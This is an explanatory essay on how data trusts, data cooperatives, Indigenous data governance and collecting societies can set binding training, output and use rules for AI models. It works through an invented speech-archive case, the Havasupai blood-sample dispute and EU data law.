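# Collective Consent Bodies and Binding Rules for AI Models: Data Trusts, Indigenous Data Governance and Licensing Collectives

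## What collective consent bodies are and how their rules can reach a model

A collective consent body is an organization that grants, refuses or conditions the use of data or works on behalf of a group. Collecting societies have long done this for songwriters. Indigenous nations do it for knowledge about their people and lands, and lawyers and technologists have more recently proposed trusts and cooperatives that would do it for personal data. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) want all of this material to train their models. In return, some groups want a say in what the finished model does, as well as payment.

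In an invented case, a cultural association in the main town of a community whose language has about 6,000 speakers has spent thirty years recording their speech. It has 400 hours from 140 people, a third of whom have since died. Most of it is everyday talk about subjects such as fishing and recipes, including a long quarrel about a land boundary. About 20 hours are ceremonial speech, which by custom only initiated adults may hear. A company that builds speech recognition software, which turns speech into text, asks for all 400 hours. It plans to sell the resulting model to hospitals, broadcasters and any other buyers.

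*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that transcribes more than 1,600 languages. The dataset released with it averages ten hours per language, so four hundred hours is a lot. Many of the 6,000 speakers would also like a system that transcribes their language. It would make the association's archive searchable, and health workers in Nigeria already use Meta's system to transcribe Hausa in community clinics.

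### Why individual consent falls short

The company offers to collect a signed form from each speaker, but a third of them cannot sign. Even if everyone could, the forms would not cover the other people the speakers talk about on the tapes. A woman who describes her brother's illness can sign only for herself. In an essay in P2P Foundation's *Collective Consent*, Anouk Ruhaak gives the example of patients with a particular cancer. If half of them share their records, outsiders can infer a lot about the other half, and about relatives too if the disease is genetic.

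The model will also affect people who never made a recording. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, the legal scholar Viljoen (2021) gives the example of two men, Adam and Ben. Adam, a former gang member, willingly posts photographs of his tattoos and labels them as gang signs. A company trains a tattoo-recognition tool on the pictures, and police use it to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Nobody has wronged Adam, who approves of the result, and giving him stronger rights would not help Ben. Viljoen calls the link between Adam and the company a vertical relation and the link between Adam and Ben a horizontal one, and argues that data law deals almost entirely with the vertical kind.

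The speech model creates the same sort of horizontal relations. Once it can transcribe the language, it can transcribe a phone call between two people the association never recorded. Keren and colleagues warn that others could use their system for surveillance or unwanted moderation.

In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) add the practical objection that truly informed consent from every individual has proved unworkable even for website cookies. They propose consent assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of an affected population hear from the interested parties and then decide whether to consent and on what conditions. The proposal is speculative design, so it has no track record yet.

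Under collective consent, the group may refuse to share a speaker's stories when she wants to share them, or agree to share them when she doesn't. Ruhaak would let the group's needs prevail as long as nobody's human rights or data protection rights suffer, but concedes that this leaves a wide grey zone. Viljoen's argument raises another problem, because a body that answers only to the 140 recorded speakers would leave out most of the people the model affects. Whether the association may speak for all 6,000 is a question of legitimacy, which has separate tests.

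### Three kinds of body

Data trusts and data cooperatives act on behalf of the people the data is about. In a data trust, trustees manage data or data rights under a duty of loyalty to beneficiaries. Delacroix and Lawrence (2019), in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, proposed that people pool their existing rights under laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and that trustees exercise those rights and negotiate with companies for them. Nobody has to own the data, but the trustees can do only what the statute allows. A data cooperative is a member-owned organization that manages its members' data under rules they vote on. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, likens it to a credit union. The TRANSFER Data Trust, one of the artists' projects that Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) examine in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, is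 a member-owned cooperative despite its name.

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, lands and knowledge, including data that outsiders gathered. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) sets out four principles for honoring that claim: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. It bases the authority on peoples' right to self-determination rather than on individual signatures. The United Nations reaffirmed that right in its 2007 declaration on Indigenous rights. The usual difficulty is that non-Indigenous governments and institutions hold most Indigenous data, so a nation can have a strong claim to data it cannot access. The association in the invented case has the opposite problem, because it holds the tapes but still has to show that it speaks for the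 community.

Licensing collectives start from works and the rights in them. The main example is the collecting society, which licenses many rights holders' works together and distributes the income. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/26/EU* (2014) list its tasks as granting licenses, auditing users, monitoring use, enforcing rights, and collecting and paying out money. Societies therefore know how to check on licensees, which a new trust still has to learn. But they mostly sell permission, so a storyteller who wants to stop some uses altogether may need a different kind of body. If the tapes include songs by living composers, a society may already represent those composers, and the company will have to deal with two organizations.

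### How a company's duty becomes a model's behavior

Whichever body signs it, a license binds people and companies but not a model, which is a very large set of numbers and has no duties. The company has three main ways to turn its promise into something that affects what the model does. It can make training choices, such as leaving out certain recordings. It can add filters, which are separate software that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. Or it can write terms of service that forbid customers to do certain things, which passes the promise on to them.

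How well the translation lasts depends on how the company releases the model. If the company offers access through an application programming interface (API), customers send audio to its computers and get text back without holding the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model produces. The company's filter stays between the customer and the model, and the company can close an account. A customer who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filter, or change its behavior by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Fine-tuning is not hard. Keren and colleagues adapted their smallest model to a single language in about an hour on 32 graphics processors.

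The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The copyright chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), from a working group led by Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, divides this obligation into separate commitments. Companies that sign promise to respect paywalls and machine-readable opt-outs when they gather training data from the web, and to use technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training material in an infringing way. They also promise to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, although a company that releases its model under a free and open-source license need only alert users to the prohibition in the documentation.

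COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends the public domain, notes that the final text dropped an earlier measure against memorization, a model's retention of its training material. On a plain reading, a signatory can keep the promise about outputs by filtering them, without changing the model.

### Training rules, output rules and use rules

A training rule concerns what a developer may train a model on. An output rule concerns what the model may produce, and a use rule concerns what people may use it for. Output rules and use rules together are behavior rules. After a winter of meetings the association settles on one of each:

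- **Training rule:** the company leaves the 20 hours of ceremonial speech out of training.
- **Output rule:** the model returns no transcript when someone plays it ceremonial speech.
- **Use rule:** nobody uses the model to identify or monitor speakers for the police, an immigration service or an employer.

The output rule limits recognition in an industry that competes to recognize more speech. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) defends this kind of request under the name "productive non-recognition". A community may prefer that a system not recognize or record certain speech, for reasons of protocol, privacy or resistance to surveillance. Other groups will have other concerns. *Swivuriso* (2025), which presents a South African speech dataset, names voice cloning and biometric profiling as misuses to prevent.

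A company can follow one of these rules and still break the others. Even if it obeys the training rule, its model will learn the sounds and most of the words of the language from the other 380 hours, and will probably transcribe a ceremony tolerably well. The training rule also makes the output rule harder to follow, since a company that wants to build a filter for ceremonial speech will want examples of it. The association could release the ceremonial tapes only for building the filter, or supply a list of opening formulas that trigger a refusal. Neither measure helps with the use rule, because a transcript of a phone call reads the same whether a grandson or a police officer ordered it. To follow that rule, the company has to know something about its customers.

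Existing bodies have made the most progress on rules about training. Perry and colleagues describe the Choral Data Trust, for which the Serpentine gallery in London built a dataset with fifteen UK choirs, a data steward and legal advisers. The choirs consented to training, but they do not decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition closes.

### The chain from group to remedy

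For a rule to travel from the community to the model and back, seven things have to hold.

| Link | In the invented case | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A meeting of speakers authorizes the association to negotiate | Families of dead speakers say that nobody asked them |
| Rule | "No transcript of ceremonial speech" | Elders disagree about which speech is ceremonial |
| Something the developer needs | 400 hours of tape, and people who can check transcripts | The company finds enough speech elsewhere |
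| Legal duty | The company signs a license | The company sells the model to a firm that signed nothing |
| Change in the model or its filters | A filter blocks the transcript | A customer runs the weights without the filter |
| Test | Speakers play the model recordings it has never met | The company refuses access |
| Remedy | The association ends the license and claims an agreed sum | The association cannot afford a lawyer |

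How much the developer will agree to depends largely on what it needs. Keren and colleagues trained one version of Meta's model without the recordings they had newly collected. On languages that only those recordings covered, this version made about 47 errors per hundred characters, against 23 for the version trained with them. For 13 languages that other datasets already covered, adding the recordings still cut errors from 39 to under 12, which the researchers attributed to the spontaneous and often noisy speech in them. The association's kitchen-table talk is similar material.

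But they also fine-tuned models for 11 languages on five to ten hours of recordings each. For several of these languages, the best model made fewer than five errors per hundred characters, though for one it made nearly thirty. A company that dislikes the association's terms might therefore need only ten hours of recordings from a radio station. The association should find out early whether such recordings exist.

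The association also loses its bargaining power once the company has trained its model. Ruhaak observes that rules mean little without enforcement, and that the most obvious way to guarantee enforcement is to control access to the data. But as Perry and colleagues point out, the data's influence cannot be removed from a trained model on request, and closing the archive does not change the model. The association would do well to settle the behavior rules before handing over any tapes, or to hand them over in batches, each conditional on a passed test.

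Testing the output rule requires the recordings that the company must not have. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, suggests a way around this, in which auditors bring the model to the recordings and test it in an environment that the community controls. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* provides a procedure for the test. The test set includes cases in which the system should refuse, fluent community members judge the results, and community evaluators settle disagreements and record their reasons. The procedure is still only a proposal, and its usefulness needs to be tested in practice.

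### When a rule is binding

A rule is binding, rather than just a request, only when an identified party has a duty to follow it, someone can detect a breach, someone has standing (a recognized right) to bring a complaint, and a remedy exists.

Preference signals are machine-readable notes in which creators state how AI developers should treat their work. They create no duty because, as Perry and colleagues note, they bind only those who choose to honor them. The EU Code does better on duty because its signatories are known, and rights holders can complain to them directly or through a collecting society. A signatory must deal with a well-founded complaint diligently and within a reasonable time. However, the Code's copyright chapter sets no penalty of its own, so a remedy has to come from copyright law or from the regulators who enforce the AI Act.

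Some of this has a precedent in the economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation. She found that lasting arrangements tend to have monitors who answer to the users, penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offense, and quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. Garrido-Merchán applies these findings to AI. The comparison is limited because a herder who broke the rules belonged to the community and had to go on living beside the neighbors, while an AI company is usually an outsider. Its duty to follow the community's rules, and the community's standing to enforce them, therefore have to come from a contract or a statute.

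In the invented case, the association's three rules are not equally easy to make binding, even though they are in the same signed license. The training rule is the easiest, because the association can withhold the ceremonial tapes. The output rule can bind as long as the company offers the model only through an API, where a test will show whether the filter still works. The use rule is harder to enforce. The company can promise to forbid surveillance and to close the accounts of customers who practice it, but it sees an account name and some audio and seldom knows what the customer is using the model for. If the company publishes the weights, a license can accompany them, but neither the company nor the association can identify the people who might then break the rule.

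## Testing whether a body has authority to make a rule

A license can bind a company even when the body that wrote it had no legitimate authority to make its rules. If the association in the invented case were just three collectors with access to the tapes, the company would owe them the same contractual duties. But the 6,000 speakers could fairly ask who had put the collectors in charge, and so could a nurse whose transcription software would not work because of a rule they had made.

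A body's authority to make a rule can depend on much more than the agreement of each person concerned, which is the most familiar basis for it. A dispute over blood samples in Arizona is an example.

### The Havasupai blood samples

In 1989 a member of the Havasupai Tribe, which lives at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow. The Arizona Court of Appeals described what followed in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), though on this kind of appeal it had to read the facts in the plaintiffs' favor. Markow also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her the Havasupai would probably not be interested, but she prepared a schizophrenia grant application almost immediately. Between 1990 and 1992 the researchers took blood from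 more than 200 people. By November 1991 Markow had reported that she could not link the diabetes to the tribe's genes. Researchers kept using the blood for another decade, for at least four doctoral dissertations and for papers on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia, although the Havasupai believe their people originated in the canyon.

Accounts differ on what the Havasupai consented to. The tribal council authorized diabetes research in May 1990, according to *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, but the consent forms described a study of "behavioral/medical disorders". *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* reports that the donors believed the research would cover only diabetes. Markow said she had permission for wider genetic studies, according to the New York Times article in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai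 Settlement* (2010).

Suppose Markow was right, the form had also mentioned migration, and every donor had understood it. The migration papers would still have been about the origins of the Havasupai as a people, including members who gave no blood, and no donor could agree to that on those members' behalf. The tribe's lawyers named this harm separately, accusing the university of invading the "cultural and religious privacy" of the tribe as well as the "personal privacy" of its members. Removing the donors' names would not have prevented it because, as *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out, anonymous samples can still harm a group when the group's name stays attached to them.

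The tribe sued for itself and for its members, under a doctrine that lets a government act on behalf of its citizens. A federal court dismissed the claims it brought for its members. The later appeal concerned only whether the plaintiffs had given proper notice of their claims, and the parties settled in 2010. The university's regents paid $700,000 to 41 members, and the tribe got an agreement to collaborate on health, education and economic development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010). Couzin-Frankel (2010), in *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent*, reported that the university would also return more than 100 DNA samples. The settlement therefore left open whether a people has a legal claim to cultural privacy.

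Research guidelines have not filled the gap. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a review of 38 of them, found that many promise to protect a community from harm without specifying how. Some recommend broad consent to unspecified "future research", which is close to what went wrong in Arizona.

### Four views of who should decide

Suppose an initiated woman wants the speech model to transcribe a ceremonial chant she recorded for the association, but the elders want the model to refuse. On a consent theory of authority, a rule binds only people who have agreed to it, so the woman decides about her own recording unless she once agreed to follow the elders' rulings. The CARE principles are based instead on self-determination, the right of a people to run its own affairs. On that view, if custom puts the elders in charge of the ceremony, the woman's consent alone does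 not authorize the transcription.

Many democratic theorists start instead from the all-affected-interests principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces the principle's appeal to the basic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Under this principle, a historian from another country who wants to read the chant also has some claim to a vote.

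The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nobody can choose the voters by looking at whom a decision actually affects, because that depends on what the voters decide. The historian loses something if the model refuses to transcribe the chant, and the elders lose something if it agrees. The electorate therefore has to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Somebody must also set the agenda, which widens the electorate further. Goodin accepted the conclusion, which was to give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

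A vote open to everyone would be little use to 6,000 speakers of a language in a country of millions. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, imagines a decision that affects a thousand people, with a million unaffected people also allowed to vote. Goodin answers that people with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz doubts this because people often vote from prejudice, or from "nosy" preferences about how others should live. The speakers would control their own ceremonies only while their neighbors did not care. Goodin conceded that a worldwide vote was impossible and suggested substitutes. A body can decide only matters in which its own voters have a direct interest, or outsiders can be compensated for the harm its decisions do them.

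Viljoen compares two imaginary bodies that collect the same detailed records of household water use. Watercorp is a company that might sell its findings to advertisers and insurers. Waterorg is the public water authority of a drought-prone town, and it wants to share out scarce water fairly. A consent theorist has to treat them alike and say that both are wrong to collect data from a household that objects. Viljoen thinks Waterorg may be legitimate even if it makes participation compulsory, because residents have a say in its goals and the constitution limits what it may do. Watercorp's households can at best leave or get paid, and neither gives them any influence over what the company does with the data.

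In the dispute over the chant, someone who follows Viljoen would check whether women like the singer had any part in making the rule, and whether the rule treats them as equals. If all the elders are men and no woman has ever had a hearing, the rule could fail on that ground even though custom supports it.

### Five tests

Someone who has to sign or judge a license needs more than any one of these theories. Together they support five tests, and a rule should pass all of them.

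The body needs a mandate that covers the rule in question, meaning authorization from its members, law or custom. The Havasupai council's approval of diabetes research authorized only that research. If a meeting authorized the association to negotiate about transcription, the association still has no mandate to license synthetic voices. Some mandates come from a statute, as when extended collective licensing lets a collecting society license the works of non-members.

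A third of the recorded speakers have died, so somebody else has to give authorization for them. Goodin (2011) finds in *Democratically Binding* that guardianship for people who cannot act for themselves works tolerably well when the guardian is close enough to know their interests and care about them. The same reasoning applies to the dead, so a daughter is a better guardian than the association's treasurer, and probably better than a great-grandson.

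Mandates become outdated, so members also need accountability, meaning some continuing control over the people who act for them. They may be able to vote, remove leaders through a set procedure, or leave. In a trust, the trustees owe them a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of loyalty. Ruhaak, in the P2P Foundation essay, favors arrangements that make decision-makers easy to replace. These mechanisms are not interchangeable. A member who can leave but cannot vote is in much the same position as a Watercorp household. Anyone judging a body should find out who can remove its leaders, how, and whether anyone has tried.

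Even if a body has a perfect mandate, its rule must also be within scope, which means it must protect an interest that the group has a claim to. Members cannot give a body powers they lack, so 6,000 people with no right to stop a neighbor from writing about them do not gain that right by voting. They do have claims to their own voices, to knowledge they have kept private and to safety from surveillance. The Havasupai could reasonably claim control over their blood and over what scientists did with it. They had no similar claim against an archaeologist who argued from stone tools that people had crossed from Asia, although that argument contradicts the same belief. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin separates the question of who should vote from that of which matters anyone should decide by voting.

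Nearly every behavior rule also restricts people outside the group, and the body has to treat them fairly. A filter for ceremonial speech might block ordinary prayers in a related language, whose speakers have never heard of the association. A rule can be fair to people who had no vote on it. Goodin's example is tourists, who must obey the road rules of the country they are driving in, but those rules burden tourists little and protect them too. A body that cannot give outsiders a vote can adapt Goodin's substitutes by making the rule no broader than its own interest requires and offering redress for mistakes. The association could test its filter on the related language before release and give users a way to complain when the filter wrongly blocks them.

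Finally, the rule must be open to revision. Goodin argues that one electorate has no right to bind the next, because the next has an equal right to govern itself. The elders' grandchildren may want the chants transcribed, or more of them hidden. The GovLab's *Reimagining Data Governance for AI* (2025) proposes "social licensing", in which a community and the users of its data keep negotiating after the first agreement. It also supplies sample legal clauses for this.

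The association can relax a refusal at any time, but it cannot fully withdraw a permission once the company has trained the model, which is a reason to begin with strict terms. However, delay can also harm a language with few young speakers, which may not have decades to wait for a useful model. Verhulst and Addo, in *Beyond checking a box*, weigh the misuse of data against such "missed use".

### When members disagree

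The tests work only if it is clear who the members are, and often it isn't. It may be unclear whether the community includes emigrants' children who understand the language but never speak it, a schoolteacher from elsewhere who learned it, or families who have left the traditional religion. A vote cannot settle this, because somebody must first decide who may vote. Ruhaak would include only the people a decision affects, but that raises Goodin's problem again.

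In practice, a body has to start from an existing list or custom, such as a tribal roll, and let anyone missing from it appeal. Verhulst and Addo say that consultation must include people who have traditionally had no say. The group that should decide may also differ from rule to rule. Initiated adults have the best claim to decide about ceremonies, while a rule against surveillance affects anyone who speaks the language on the phone.

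Even with an agreed list, a majority can treat a minority badly. Suppose the company offers to pay for the right to imitate the community's forty singers, and the other 5,960 people want a share of the money. If everyone has one vote, the singers lose. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) argues that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects that person. It rejects a proposal from Goodin and Tanasoca, which it describes as giving everyone the same total voting power to concentrate on the decisions they care about most. Either scheme would help the singers. But measuring how much each of 6,000 people stands to lose would be a large job and would cause disputes, so it is simpler to require each singer's agreement.

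A majority has a better case for refusing a use on a member's behalf than for permitting one. If it lets a company clone an unwilling singer's voice, it gives away something that belongs to her. If it refuses to license a communal chant she would have liked to sell, it withholds something she shares with everyone else, and she can still license her own voice for pop songs. Goodin defends supermajorities as a protection for entrenched minorities. He also holds that some rights should not be subject to any vote, because the reasons for letting people vote are also reasons to respect those rights.

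A dissenting choir member can resign, but leaving a data body achieves much less. In Viljoen's water example, a resident named Cate objects to the authority's plans, but withholding her records would not help because the authority can learn about homes like hers from her neighbors' records. Likewise, if one speaker withdraws her tapes before training and the other 139 stay in, the model will still be able to transcribe her. If she resigns after training, she gets nothing back and loses her vote. A body that relies on exit to protect dissenters should notify them before each handover of recordings and let people who withdraw their recordings keep voting on what the model may do.

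### Two rules compared

The company now plans a general assistant that can sing and answer questions in the language. Members propose two rules for the license: "do not clone our singers' voices" and "do not criticize our religion". A lawyer could write either rule into the contract, and the company could train the model to follow it most of the time.

| Test | "Do not clone our singers' voices" | "Do not criticize our religion" |
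|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Each singer can authorize the rule | Believers can authorize it, but only for themselves |
| Accountability | Singers can replace their negotiators | The rule may shield the leaders who asked for it |
| Scope | Protects each singer's own voice | Controls what other people may read and discuss |
| Outsiders | Users can choose another voice | Students, journalists and former believers lose honest answers |
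| Revision | A singer can change her mind | The rule suppresses arguments for changing it |

The rule about voices easily passes the test of scope, because a synthetic copy makes an identifiable person appear to say things they never said. The rule also addresses a weakness in the usual arrangement between communities and developers. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, imagine a Vietnamese activist, Thuy, who helps a company improve its pictures of Vietnamese culture for a single payment. Better pictures also make impersonation easier, so Thuy's community has to rely on the company to protect its likeness, even if doing so reduces profits. A license with a rule about likeness would give the community firmer protection.

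The rule still needs limits. If it covered anything in the style of the community's singing, it would restrict other musicians, including singers from neighboring peoples with similar songs. It also needs an exception for a singer who has lost her voice to illness and wants a synthetic one.

The rule about religion fails on scope for the same reason that the Havasupai could not silence an archaeologist. Believers have a strong interest in their religion, but that doesn't give them a claim over what other people think of it. Lagerspetz illustrates nosy preferences with the harm that a religious fundamentalist feels at the thought of neighbors in homosexual relationships. Distress at a critical answer on a stranger's screen is a similar harm. The rule would also place a heavy burden on outsiders and on some members. A young woman who wants to know why others have left the faith would get no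 answer from the model, and the elders would face less criticism.

Supporters of the rule have a serious argument when the religion belongs to a small and persecuted minority. An assistant that repeats old slanders to a hostile majority can contribute to violence. Viljoen's concern with data that helps one group dominate another supports some protection, but narrower rules can provide it. The license could forbid the model to help users harass believers, to present invented scripture as genuine, or to disclose secret rites from the tapes. Each of these rules protects believers or material they have kept private, and leaves open whether their religion is true. The broad rule would be unobjectionable in a prayer app that the community ran for its own members, because anyone who wanted a critical view could look elsewhere.

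### Users who never agreed

Even the rule about voices governs people who had no part in making it. A film student in another country who asks for a particular singer's voice is refused under the authority of an association she cannot join or vote in. She would have no vote in an Indigenous nation either, though it is a government and most collective consent bodies are private. The license legally binds only the company, but that does little to solve the problem. As Goodin observes, a fishing quota binds only a country's own fishers but still affects all the others.

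The usual reply is that owners have always set terms without asking the public. An archive can close a collection for fifty years, and a singer can turn down an advertiser. AI companies already decide what their models will refuse without a vote by users, so the student loses no say if the association writes one of those rules instead.

This reply defends the rule about voices well, since the singers are withholding something of their own, but it defends the rule about religion poorly, because nobody owns a religion as a subject of discussion. Owning some of the training data is also different from owning the model. The association's 400 hours may be most of the training data for a speech model in one language, but a general assistant learns from vastly more, and supplying a tiny fraction of that data hardly justifies a veto over what the assistant tells everyone.

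The reply also weakens as a model becomes more widely used. If most of a country's hospitals, schools and public offices depend on one model, dissatisfied users cannot go elsewhere, and the owner's terms work much like laws. The model then resembles public infrastructure. Viljoen describes proposals to manage citizens' data under public control and for public goals, and there is a similar case for managing a dominant model this way.

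Models can go in this direction to different degrees. Goodin's chapter in Fung and Gray lists four features of people's dealings with one another that strengthen the case for a shared say: their frequency, range, depth and certainty. The film student encounters the rule about voices once and can work around it. A nurse who dictates every consultation into the model is subject to its filters all day, in matters that affect her patients' health, and cannot avoid them.

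But the comparison with infrastructure is at least as strong an objection to the company's own terms as to the association's, so it is a weak argument for letting the company write all the rules. It does support public limits on anyone who writes rules for such a model, and a stricter standard of fairness to outsiders as more people depend on it. The association can reasonably ask for a broad ceremonial filter in a specialist speech model with several competitors, and accept some wrongful refusals, but in a model that a national health service relies on, the filter should not block a transcript that a patient needs. Any rule about what users of the health service's model may read or argue about would need at least the approval of a legislature that those users can vote out.

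## Setting up a data trust or data cooperative

Before it signs a license, the association in the invented case needs a legal form that lets it hold the rights, answer to the speakers and pay its bills. Data trusts and data cooperatives are two such forms. The founders of either have to decide what the members pool, who controls it, what duty the managers owe, how a member leaves and where the money comes from. What the members pool matters most, because the body can bargain only with what its members are able to give it.

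### What the members pool

Several parties have rights in the same 400 hours of tape. The association owns the tapes and probably also holds the right in the recordings that most countries give to whoever organized them. The speakers, or the heirs of those who have died, may have rights in the stories and songs they performed. Living speakers also have privacy rights in their recorded voices. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), these include the rights to see their personal data, to have it deleted in some circumstances and to withdraw consent. The GDPR does not protect the dead, so a body that pooled only privacy rights would not cover the third of the speakers who have died.

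Each of these gives the association a different kind of power. As owner of the tapes, it can refuse access or set terms, but its terms bind only a company that signs. Copyright also binds companies that have signed nothing, although exceptions for automated analysis weaken it. Privacy rights bind those companies too, but each person has to exercise them, which takes time and knowledge. Delacroix and Lawrence add that these rights have less effect when people use them one at a time. A developer would notice if all 140 speakers or their heirs withdrew together.

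Delacroix and Lawrence doubt that making individuals the owners of their data, as some people would prefer, would give them much control. They compare rights in data to the rights of people whose land borders a river, who have to share it with everyone upstream and downstream. For example, the association's tapes include the long quarrel between two neighbors about a land boundary, and neither neighbor can release that recording without exposing the other.

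### How a trust works in law

To create a trust, someone transfers property or rights to trustees, who hold them for other people, the beneficiaries. A trust deed sets out the terms. The trustees can sign licenses and sue in their own names, but they must use what they hold only for the beneficiaries. A trustee who took a consulting job with the speech company would probably break this duty of loyalty, and the beneficiaries could ask a court to remove her and make her hand over what she earned. An ordinary contract gives much weaker protection, because each side may pursue its own interests.

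English law, on which many countries' trust law draws, requires certainty about what the trustees hold. Lawyers disagree about whether data meets this requirement. Delacroix and Lawrence reject the doubts raised in a 2019 legal report by Chris Reed and two law firms. Their proposal does not depend on the answer, though, because their trustees would hold statutory rights over the data. The association can largely avoid this dispute because tapes and copyright are certainly property.

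The law also requires certainty about the beneficiaries, which means a court must be able to tell whether any given person is one. "Speakers of the language" may be too vague. The deed could instead refer to the people on a register, and anyone left off could appeal to be added. Alternatively, the association could set up a charitable trust, which serves a purpose such as preserving the language and needs no list of beneficiaries. But a public authority usually supervises a charity's trustees, so the speakers would have less power over the trustees.

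Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts to exist side by side, with public or private funding and different terms, so that people can choose one that suits them and switch when it no longer does. The trustees would negotiate consent for all their members at once, and researchers could get large sets of data whose use the members had already authorized. The idea suits people who produce new data every day with their phones and loyalty cards, but it works less well for speakers of a small language. If they divided themselves between two trusts, a company could deal with the less demanding one.

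The deed binds the trustees but not the company, so even a perfect trust needs a license with rules about the model. The trust mainly ensures that the people who negotiate the license are loyal to the speakers.

### One member, one vote

Each member of a cooperative normally has one vote, no matter how many hours of recordings she contributed. The members elect a board, which runs the organization between meetings.

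| Decision | Trust | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| What members pool | Rights they transfer to the trustees | Rights they transfer, or keep and let the cooperative negotiate over |
| Who decides | Trustees, within the deed | Members, through votes and an elected board |
| Managers' duty | To the beneficiaries | Usually to the cooperative as a whole |
| How a member leaves | As the deed provides | By resigning under the cooperative's rules |
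| Who pays | A founder, grants or license fees | Members' shares and dues, grants or license fees |

Suppose two years into the license the company offers a large sum to drop the rule against surveillance. The members of a cooperative could accept by majority vote, and those who needed the money might well vote for it. Trustees would have to refuse if the deed made the rule permanent. But if a later generation wanted the chants transcribed, a cooperative could change its rules at a meeting, while trustees whose deed contained no power to amend it might have to go to court.

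Trusts and cooperatives can borrow features from each other. A trust deed can let the beneficiaries elect trustees and amend the terms by a two-thirds vote. A cooperative can require a larger majority for certain decisions, or the separate agreement of the people most affected, such as the singers. The association could also put the tapes and copyright in a trust whose trustees a cooperative elects, though a body with little money may not want to run two organizations.

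### What European law lets members hand over

The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 regulates data intermediation services, which connect people who have data with companies that want to use it. One kind is the data cooperative, which helps its members exercise their rights and negotiates terms for them "before they consent to the processing of personal data". The members, not the cooperative, give consent. A recital in the act's preamble adds that GDPR rights are personal and that nobody can waive them.

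A European cooperative cannot take over its members' data-protection rights, and a majority cannot consent for a member who votes no. The cooperative can negotiate an offer, recommend it and give each member an easy way to accept.

It is less clear whether a member can appoint the cooperative to exercise her rights for her. A recital in the European Commission's 2020 proposal stated that individuals could not delegate their rights to a cooperative. In 2021 a committee of the European Parliament also argued that people must exercise their rights in their own name, without an intermediary acting in their place. The final text drops the statement about delegation and keeps only the statement that individuals cannot waive their rights. Another recital describes services that help individuals give and withdraw consent and ask for access or deletion.

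The law seems to allow a cooperative to send a deletion request on a member's instructions, as long as she can change her mind. It is much less certain that trustees could use their own judgment to exercise her rights, as Delacroix and Lawrence propose. The GDPR separately allows people to authorize certain non-profit organizations to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, which gives a qualifying body one clear role in enforcement.

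The Act also requires a service that deals with individuals to act in their best interest and, where appropriate, to advise them on what a company intends to do with their data before they consent. A recital describes the best-interest duty as fiduciary, which brings the managers of a cooperative close to the position of trustees. The service must also keep a log of its activity and let individuals withdraw consent. Regulators can fine or suspend a service that breaks the rules.

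But the association would probably fall outside these rules. They apply to services that aim to create commercial relationships between an open-ended number of people and data users, whereas the association licenses its own archive to one company. They also exclude services that focus on copyright-protected content. If the association's members want the protections, they should write them into its constitution. Being outside the rules has some advantage, because a regulated service is not allowed to use the data for its own purposes. A cooperative under the Act would therefore need another arrangement to train its own speech model.

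These rules may soon change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), issued in November as part of the Digital Omnibus package, would repeal the Act and move its rules into another law, the Data Act. Registration would become voluntary, and an intermediary could offer other services within the same company if it kept the functions separate. The Commission proposed the changes partly because it had found the existing rules too strict for providers to develop a sustainable business.

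A June compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) kept the voluntary scheme. In *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, EDRi objects that mandatory registration was meant to back the label of trusted intermediary with enforceable obligations, and warns that the label could become nominal.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that talks between the institutions cannot start until the Parliament also has a position. In early December, the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's negotiations had paused because its largest political group was divided. The 2022 Act therefore still applies, but a body that registers now can expect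 the rules to change.

Another part of the package could matter more to a cooperative's bargaining power. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the member states want to let companies with a "legitimate interest" train AI on personal data without consent, although people could still object. A cooperative whose only asset is its members' consent would then have much less to sell. It could still organize objections, but it would have to persuade each member to make one.

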